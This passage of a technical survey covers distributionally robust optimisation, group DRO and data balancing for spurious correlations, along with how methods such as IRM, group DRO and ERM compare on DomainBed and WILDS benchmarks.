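In the worst case, an error rate of 5 per cent rises to 27 per cent, and one of 10 per cent to 40 per cent. The classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, unless the ball is so large that the worst case is 100 per cent for every classifier. A classifier's worst-case error is the same whether its mistakes are all on cows on sand or spread evenly over the four groups, because the adversary can put more weight on mistakes in any group.

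In practice, developers train with a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues prove that if the model can represent any function and has unlimited data, DRO with these losses still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For finite data and a model with a single output, they show that ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, could settle at any point where DRO training can settle. Steeper losses are more sensitive to outliers, which is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' findings.

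Hu and colleagues compared DRO with ERM on eight datasets, using linear models and a KL ball. DRO had a higher ordinary test error on all eight, sometimes slightly and sometimes substantially. Their theorem implies that its worst-case error over the ball was no lower than ERM's either.

The result does not apply to regression, where the same loss usually serves for training and testing. DRO and ERM can also differ in classification, because a steeper loss can produce a different classifier when the model or the data are limited, and on CelebA the worst-group accuracies of CVaR and ERM differed by 12 points. But any resulting improvement is a side effect of the loss and the model, because the ball contains no information about which groups matter. Hu and colleagues recommend supplying that information by letting the adversary change only the proportions of known groups.

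### Worst-case training and invariance

If the uncertainty set consists of the training environments, DRO minimises the largest of their risks. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a slightly more general version,

$$\min_f \max_{e}\ [R^e(f) - r_e],$$

where the baselines $r_e$ can stop a noisy environment from dominating. The reweighting result mentioned earlier covers this version too: a solution is a stationary point of a weighted sum $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$ with non-negative weights. At the minimum, no small change to $f$ can reduce all the risks that are tied for worst, which is possible only if some weighted combination of their gradients is zero. Minimax training thus amounts to ERM on reweighted data.

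Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, extend this to infinite sets of distributions. If the risks are not convex, as with neural networks, the DRO solution may be a local maximum of the weighted sum, which training on reweighted data would not find. The usual DRO algorithms also miss such solutions, so Słowik and Bottou see no substantial practical difference between DRO and reweighting. They also prove a converse, that any local minimum of a weighted sum of risks solves the minimax problem for some choice of baselines. Choosing the proportions of the training data and choosing the baselines are therefore closely related decisions. They suggest setting the baseline for each environment to the lowest risk that the same kind of model reaches when trained on that environment alone.

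The worked example with the cause $X_1$ and the effect $X_2$ shows what reweighting cannot do. As before, $s$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Let $t$ be the variance of the noise in $X_2$, which is 1 in both. The predictor $w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2$ has risk

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 s + (1 - w_2)^2 s + w_2^2\, t.$$

The risk never falls as $s$ rises, so $s = 20$ is always the worst training environment. The minimax predictor is therefore the best one for that environment, with weights of 1/21 on $X_1$ and 20/21 on $X_2$. Other weightings of the two environments would give $X_2$ a weight between 10/11 and 20/21, far from zero.

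| Predictor | Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Risk at $s=10$, $t=1$ | Risk at $s=20$, $t=1$ | Risk at $s=10$, $t=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1/16 and 15/16 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 87.9 |
| Minimax over training environments | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 90.7 |
| Minimax with $t$ up to 100 | 5/6 and 1/6 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| Invariant | 1 and 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

When the noise in $X_2$ rises to a variance of 100, the minimax predictor is slightly worse than ERM and about nine times worse than the invariant one. DRO would have avoided this if its uncertainty set had included values of $t$ up to 100. It would then have beaten the invariant predictor in all three environments, because a noisy $X_2$ still carries some information about $Y$.

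But the developer would have had to know which variance might change and by how much. A generic ball is a poor substitute for that knowledge. A KL ball around the training environment with $s = 10$ would need a radius of about 47 to contain the version with $t = 100$. That ball would also contain distributions that put all their probability on events with a training probability of $10^{-20}$.

The invariant predictor requires no limit on $t$, but the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ must stay the same. Suppose a new environment reverses that relation to $Y \leftarrow -X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, s)$, while $X_2$ still follows $Y$ with a noise variance of 1. At $s = 10$, the invariant predictor's risk rises to 50, while the predictor that is minimax over the training environments has a risk of only 1.02.

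## Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO limits the adversary to changing the proportions of known groups, as Hu and colleagues recommend. The developer defines the groups before training and labels every training example with its group. The trained model does not need group labels for new inputs.

### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Let $P_1, \dots, P_m$ be the distributions of the $m$ groups, and let $R_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups:

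$$\mathcal{U} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \ :\ q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \right\}.$$

The expected loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$, which is a weighted average of the group losses. Such an average can't exceed the largest group loss, and the adversary reaches that value by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Therefore

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] = \max_{g} R_g(\theta).$$

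*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains this in terms of linear programming. The objective is linear in the proportions, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible proportions.

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.1 on images of cows on grass, 2.0 on cows on sand, 1.2 on camels on grass and 0.2 on camels on sand. An equal mixture of the four groups gives a loss of 0.875, and a mixture of half cows on sand and half camels on grass gives 1.6. The highest loss any mixture can give is 2.0, when every image shows cows on sand. If cows on sand and camels on grass each make up only 5 per cent of the training images, the average loss that ERM minimises is about 0.3, whereas group DRO minimises the highest group loss, which is 2.0 here.

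### The online algorithm

One way to minimise the largest group loss is to train at each step on whichever group is currently worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that an earlier algorithm of this kind was sometimes unstable. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and changes the weights gradually. Each step has three parts:

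1. Draw a group at random, and then a training example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step that reduces the loss on the example, with a length proportional to the group's weight.

In practice they use small batches instead of single examples. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use the same kind of update in a variant of the method and apply it to all groups at once. With ordinary group losses, it becomes

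$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta_q R_g(\theta))}{\sum_{h} q_h \exp(\eta_q R_h(\theta))}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_{g} q_g \nabla R_g(\theta).$$

Here is one such update for the cow and camel groups, with equal starting weights and $\eta_q = 0.1$:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | $\exp(0.1 \times \text{loss})$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 0.1 | 0.250 | 1.010 | 0.231 |
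| Cows on sand | 2.0 | 0.250 | 1.221 | 0.279 |
| Camels on grass | 1.2 | 0.250 | 1.127 | 0.257 |
| Camels on sand | 0.2 | 0.250 | 1.020 | 0.233 |

The change is small, but it compounds because a group's weight depends on the sum of all its losses so far. If the losses stayed the same, cows on sand would have 98 per cent of the weight after 50 updates. In real training, their loss falls as the model learns to recognise them, and another group can then gain weight.

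For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected gap between their algorithm's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but the algorithm worked well on them and added less than 5 per cent to training time.

### The three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks. The first is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In this dataset, 95 per cent of the birds of each kind have the matching background. The second task is to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where very few of the blond people are men.

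The third dataset, MultiNLI, consists of pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used negation to make a contradiction, so the spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Of the pairs where it does, 76 per cent are contradictions.

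Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the size of every group, although their table swaps the two kinds of bird. With the birds the right way round, the training sets look like this:

| Dataset | Label | Number of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | 3,498 on land, 184 on water |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird | 56 on land, 1,057 on water |
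| CelebA | Not blond | 71,629 women, 66,874 men |
| CelebA | Blond | 22,880 women, 1,387 men |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 57,498 without negation, 11,158 with |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 67,376 without negation, 1,521 with |
| MultiNLI | Neutral | 66,630 without negation, 1,992 with |

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on each task, using ResNet-50 for the images and the language model BERT for the sentences.

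### Perfect fitting and regularisation

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three ways of training. "Strong penalty" means a much larger than usual penalty on large weights, and "early stopping" means training for one pass through the data for images and three for text.

| Training | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
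| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

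With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI. Both methods fitted at least 99 per cent of the training examples in every group, and at that point their objectives agree. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the training data, the average loss is $\sum_g p_g R_g$. No single term can exceed the total, so

$$\max_g R_g \le \frac{R^{\text{avg}}}{\min_g p_g}.$$

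The smallest group in Waterbirds is 1.2 per cent of the data, so an average training loss of 0.0001 means no group's loss is above 0.0086. When the average loss is zero, every group loss is zero, and the model is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. The group weights also stop changing, because each is multiplied by $\exp(0) = 1$.

The ERM network classified 99.9 per cent of the training images in its worst CelebA group correctly but only 41.1 per cent of the test images, so its low worst-group accuracy is a failure to generalise. The argument has a limit, because networks that agree on every training example can still differ on new ones. On Waterbirds, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 17 points even though the ERM and group DRO networks both fitted all the training data.

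Regularisation keeps a network from fitting the training data perfectly, so ERM and group DRO again produce different models. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy on its worst training group fell to 35.7 per cent, because errors in a small group hardly affect the average loss that ERM minimises. Group DRO's worst-group training accuracy was 97.5 per cent. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this advantage carried over to new images. Stronger penalties did not help BERT, but early stopping did.

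Early stopping made ERM much worse on the two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, so comparing group DRO with ERM stopped at the same point exaggerates the benefit there. Compared with fully trained ERM, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

### Adjusting for small groups

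Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model, the difference between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's training loss that stands for the expected gap:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat{R}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

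Here $\hat{R}_g$ is the training loss, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. At $C = 2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two groups therefore count as equally bad when the training loss of the waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower. The same term would have no effect on ERM because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

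With this adjustment, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 3 points. Setting $C = 2$ worked best on Waterbirds, while $C = 4$ raised accuracy on the small groups but lowered it on the large ones.

### The objective or the balance of the data

Group DRO gives small groups more weight than ERM does, and it adjusts the weights as the losses change. A simpler way to give small groups more weight is to balance the groups once, before training. Sagawa and colleagues tried this by sampling all groups equally often. They tuned the methods on worst-group accuracy in the validation data.

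| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Equal sampling | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling produced almost 90% of the improvement on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, it did slightly worse than ERM, and only group DRO helped.

Sagawa and colleagues also construct a non-convex example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. But as Słowik and Bottou point out, the usual DRO algorithms tend not to find such solutions.

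Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods more thoroughly. They tried 50 random settings for each method on each dataset, ran each setting five times and selected settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. One of their balancing methods samples the groups equally often. The other discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, leaving 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. They also included the toxic-comment task from WILDS.

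| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead over balancing comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data averages 82.2 per cent and group DRO 81.3. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Only 7 per cent of the second sentences contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Discarding therefore removes about 96 per cent of the data to eliminate a weak correlation. Group DRO can correct for such a correlation more mildly because its weights depend on the losses.

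Tuning with group labels raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 85.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 79.7 per cent on CelebA, compared with the 60.0 and 41.1 per cent that Sagawa and colleagues reported for standard training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO over the four datasets. Using group labels to tune ERM therefore added more than twice the 7 points that group DRO added by also using them in training.

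Discarding also depends less on regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, it lost 1.5 points on average, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and about 12 for equal sampling. When a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. Reweighting examples therefore can't move that boundary the way removing them can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for maximum-margin classifiers, discarding data to balance the groups reduces worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

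### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing the data for a small part of the network may be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ERM networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95 per cent correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent on the original test images and 93.7 per cent on the grey ones. For a network trained without mismatched backgrounds, the figures were 38.4 and 94.0 per cent. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background when it was present.

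The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues keep the earlier layers trained by ERM and replace the last layer with a new one, fitted on validation data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The method requires group labels only for the validation set, which the other methods also use for tuning.

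| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Retraining one layer thus roughly matches group DRO on three of the four tasks, and it takes much less computation than training the network again. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that, at least on these benchmarks, retraining works mainly because the held-out data are better balanced across groups. When these data had the same group proportions as the training data, retraining did no better than ERM, and when they were better balanced, worst-group accuracy rose sharply. The researchers had first suspected that the features of training examples collapse towards a typical value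 for each class, which held-out examples would avoid, but their measurements did not support this.

Last-layer retraining can only use features that the earlier layers have kept. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues placed a simple digit above a picture of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the retrained last layer could not reliably recover the vehicle, although it could when the correlation was 99 per cent. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrain the classifier on features selected from all layers and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

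### Training without group labels

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, so several methods are designed to find the neglected examples automatically. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ERM model for a limited number of passes and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the training data with each of these examples repeated many times. They expect a model that has not yet memorised its training data to make most of its errors on examples that contradict the spurious correlation.

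On Waterbirds, the collected errors included 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19 per cent of the errors but only 1.2 per cent of the training data. Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds, 81.1 on CelebA, 72.6 on MultiNLI and 69.3 on toxic comments. On average, it closed 75 per cent of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

Two further tests suggest that this method also works by changing the balance of the data. Replacing each collected error with a random example from the same group lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by only 0.7 points. Removing all the waterbirds on water from the errors lowered it by 6 points. These birds appear on their usual background, but waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the dataset, so the extra copies had also been correcting a class imbalance.

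CVaR also gives more weight to examples with high losses, but its worst-group accuracy was much lower, at 75.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 64.4 per cent on CelebA. Liu and colleagues attribute this to CVaR selecting the worst examples afresh at each step. At some points in training on Waterbirds, its selection contained only 20 per cent of the waterbirds on land. The worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell to 77.1 per cent when they recomputed its errors every ten passes.

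Just Train Twice still needs group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 40.6 on CelebA. About 119 labelled validation images were enough for Waterbirds, but someone had to know that the background was the problem. The size of its gain over ERM is also uncertain. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1 per cent, compared with 73.5 for a well-tuned ERM model. Sampling the classes equally often, which also needs no group labels in training, reached 76.2.

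More recent methods use the labelled validation set more directly. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method that weights each training example by how well it fits a reference distribution. An image with an ambiguous background can receive a high weight even if it belongs to a large group. The method's worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded that of several methods that use group labels for all the training data.

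### Results on more datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. Their main results cover the case where attributes are unlabelled, even in the validation data, so methods designed for groups treat each class as a group. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9 per cent for ERM, 64.5 for group DRO and 66.2 for last-layer retraining. Sampling the classes equally often reached 64.3, almost the same as group DRO.

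The gains behind these averages vary widely between datasets. About 60 per cent of group DRO's total gain over ERM comes from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with classes of unequal size, where accuracy rose from 41.7 to 74.7 per cent. Last-layer retraining gained most on CheXpert and Waterbirds. It probably does well on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues placed each kind of bird equally often on land and water in the validation set, so the new last layer is trained on balanced backgrounds even without group labels.

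Yang and colleagues also measured how much balancing the data helps for the earlier layers (the representation) or for the last layer (the classifier). They separated four kinds of shift, including attribute imbalance, where some attributes are rare in training whatever the label, and attribute generalisation, where some attributes appear only at test time.

| Change in worst-group accuracy from ERM (points) | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
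|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced representation | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Balanced classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Retraining the last layer on balanced data therefore helps with the first two kinds of shift, but neither form of balancing helps with attributes missing from the training data.

They found that missing group labels are less of a problem if training stops when accuracy on the worst class is highest. This lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points compared with stopping at the best possible moment, while stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. The method worked on six datasets where class and group problems often overlap, and it might work less well where the classes are balanced but the groups are not.

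In 2025, Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended group DRO to cases where a single classifier cannot suit all groups. Their network has shared earlier layers and a separate last layer, or expert, for each of the $m$ groups. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the loss of expert $i$ on group $j$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{i,i}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{i,j}(\theta) \right].$$

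The first term trains each expert on its own group, and the second penalises the pair of expert and group with the highest loss. (They write the maximum over all weightings of the $m^2$ losses, but it is reached by putting all the weight on a single pair, for the same reason as in group DRO.) The group of a new input is unknown, so the network either averages the experts' outputs or uses a small additional network to set each expert's weight.

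On CelebA, the new method had a worst-group accuracy of 89.4 per cent, compared with 85.7 for group DRO. On Waterbirds the figures were 86.3 and 84.1 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs. Over eight of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, the new method averaged 69.5 per cent, or 70.0 with the additional network, and group DRO averaged 67.4. Giving group DRO several last layers raised its average only to 67.8, so the new method's objective seems to account for most of the improvement. But weighting the groups equally averaged 68.7 per cent, better than group DRO and less than a point below the new method without the additional network.

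*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested methods under harder conditions, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation that also held in the validation set. So few validation examples contradicted the correlation that tuning became unreliable. Methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent method adds altered images to the training data to break the correlation, and needs no group labels. However, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a model that already relied on the spurious feature, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

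Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their positive predictions were false alarms. This could be a serious problem in medical diagnosis.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied models that output a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one at a stated rate. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89 per cent of all test images but only 51 per cent of those in the worst group. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap under every training method they tried and mattered far more than the choice of method.

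### Groups nobody named

Group DRO protects only against changes in the proportions of the named groups. Suppose a model classifies 90 per cent of the images correctly in each of the four cow and camel groups. Its accuracy is then 90 per cent on every mixture of them. But suppose also that a tenth of the images in each group show night scenes, and that the model gets all of these wrong. Every mixture of the groups contains 10 per cent night scenes, so the distribution of images from a camera used mainly at night lies outside the uncertainty set.

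Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO when the developer names the wrong attributes. On CelebA, they replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Together with hair colour, this gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 when training used the correct groups and 37.8 for ERM. This is encouraging, but lipstick is presumably a good substitute for gender in photographs of celebrities, and a developer who overlooks an attribute may not have included such a close substitute.

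Naming every attribute that might matter is not practical either, because each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. With ten such attributes, including gender, the 1,387 images of blond men in CelebA would be divided among 512 groups, an average of fewer than three per group.

Some extensions allow for changes within the named groups. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes group-conditional DRO, a 2021 method that also weights examples differently within the same group, for cases where the groups do not capture the spurious correlation. Konti and colleagues surround each group with a Wasserstein ball, so that the adversary can both shift the examples in a group and change the group's share. Both methods enlarge the uncertainty set, but they bring back the difficulty of choosing which changes within a group are plausible.

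Another approach is to search for unnamed groups. Delzer and Bender tried a technique that maps which parts of each image influenced a model's decision and then clusters the maps, so a person can label whole clusters at once. It worked poorly for complex features and very small minority groups.

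## What domain generalisation benchmarks show

On most domain generalisation benchmarks, neither IRM nor group DRO beats a carefully tuned ERM model. Either the two methods do not work outside simple examples, or most benchmarks contain little of the kind of distribution shift they are designed to handle.

### Testing on a hidden domain

Domain generalisation benchmarks usually use a leave-one-domain-out test. PACS, for example, has four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers train on three domains and measure accuracy on the fourth. They repeat this with each domain held out in turn and average the four results.

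The hard part is choosing settings, such as the weight $\lambda$ of the IRM penalty. Developers normally try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data that resemble the test data, but here they have no such data. Some papers did not explain how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that any rule for choosing settings assumes something about how the test domain relates to the training domains. They therefore count the rule as part of the method, and call a method without one incomplete. They compare three rules:

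- Training-domain validation keeps back part of each training domain and selects the model that is most accurate on those examples. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation hides each training domain in turn, finds the settings that do best on the hidden ones, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that all the domains, including the test domain, are draws from one population of domains.
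- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, uses labelled examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to run a benchmark, but they report its results separately.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, to compare methods under these rules. The first version of their paper, from July 2020, covers nine algorithms and seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and hidden domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Group DRO treats each training domain as a group. The table gives accuracies from that first version, averaged over all seven datasets and for Colored MNIST alone.

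| Selection rule | Average: ERM | Average: IRM | Average: group DRO | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | Colored MNIST: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Cross-validation | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

Under training-domain validation, most of the gap between ERM and the other two methods, IRM and group DRO, comes from DomainNet, a collection of object images in styles such as clip art and quick drawings. ERM scored 41.2 per cent there, IRM 35.7 and group DRO 33.7. Over the other six datasets, their averages are nearly tied at 71.3, 71.1 and 70.9 per cent respectively.

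The selection rule matters most on Colored MNIST. DomainBed holds out each of its three domains in turn for testing, and colour matches the label 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the time in them. When one of the first two is held out, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour matches the label only about half the time in the pooled data. ERM then gains little from using colour and can come close to 75 per cent accuracy, the most that the digit allows. When the reversed domain is held out, colour matches the label 85 per cent of the time in training but 10 per cent in the test, so a model that relies on colour scores near 10 per cent. Two results near 75 and one near 10 average a little over 50, which is about what ERM scored.

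Training-domain validation cannot help IRM in the reversed case, because it favours a model that uses colour over one that uses the digit's shape. On held-out data from the training domains, the first is right 85 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. Cross-validation holds out one domain for testing and another for validation, which leaves only one for training, and an invariance method needs at least two to compare. IRM leads ERM by almost 12 points only when researchers can use labelled data from the test domain to select models. Even then, IRM is about 1.8 points behind ERM on average over the other six datasets.

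The conference version, published in 2021, covers 14 algorithms and 58,000 models, and its numbers differ slightly. With training-domain validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report averages of 66.6 per cent for ERM, 65.4 for IRM, 65.6 for V-REx and 64.8 for group DRO. The highest average is 67.5, for CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across domains. With test-domain validation on Colored MNIST, IRM scores 67.7 and ERM 57.8.

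"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concludes that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point. In its own table, however, CORAL averages 65.0% accuracy under cross-validation and ERM 63.2%, a gap of 1.8 points. But the paper reports no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

Part of the explanation is that their ERM was unusually good. Replacing the 18-layer network common in earlier work with a 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, and randomly altering the training images added 0.5. Both are general improvements unrelated to domains. Most of the rival methods can also reduce to something close to ERM, because the random search may set their penalties near zero, so a method that ties with ERM may have contributed nothing.

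The result holds for these datasets and networks, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that such a negative claim cannot be proved in general. They also doubt that some of the tasks are realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the usual definition of the problem does not mention pretrained weights. DomainBed's networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so a hidden domain of photographs was not entirely new to them.

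### WILDS

WILDS, which uses shifts from real applications instead of cartoons and coloured digits, has a different rule for choosing model settings. Koh and colleagues choose them on a validation set that differs from both the training and test sets. For the camera-trap data, the training, validation and test photographs come from three separate sets of cameras. Choosing settings this way favours models that cope with new cameras, and it doesn't require using the test photographs.

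They compared ERM with IRM, group DRO and CORAL. Each dataset has its own measure of success, and higher is always better.

| Dataset and task | What is new or rare in the test | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | Cameras | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | Hospital | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batches | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
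| OGB-MolPCBA, properties of molecules | Molecular structures | 27.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat, finding wheat heads | Countries | 51.2 | not run | 47.9 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | Years, worst region | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellites | Countries | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, star ratings | Reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
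| Py150, code completion | Code repositories | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

IRM and group DRO beat ERM only on CivilComments, the only pure subpopulation shift in the list. Group DRO wins there by giving more weight to a minority group that is present in training. IRM's gain also comes from reweighting, since its implementation sampled the minority group more often, so it is not evidence for the invariance penalty. On Camelyon17, scores varied by 6 to 8 points between runs, too much to rank the methods. On iWildCam and RxRx1, IRM scored at most half as high as ERM.

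One known reason IRM fails is having too few training environments, but these datasets have many. iWildCam has over 200 training cameras and RxRx1 has 33 batches, whereas IRM needed only two environments on Colored MNIST. Koh and colleagues point out that group DRO was designed for subpopulation shift and CORAL for domain adaptation, and they expect future methods to make better use of so many domains.

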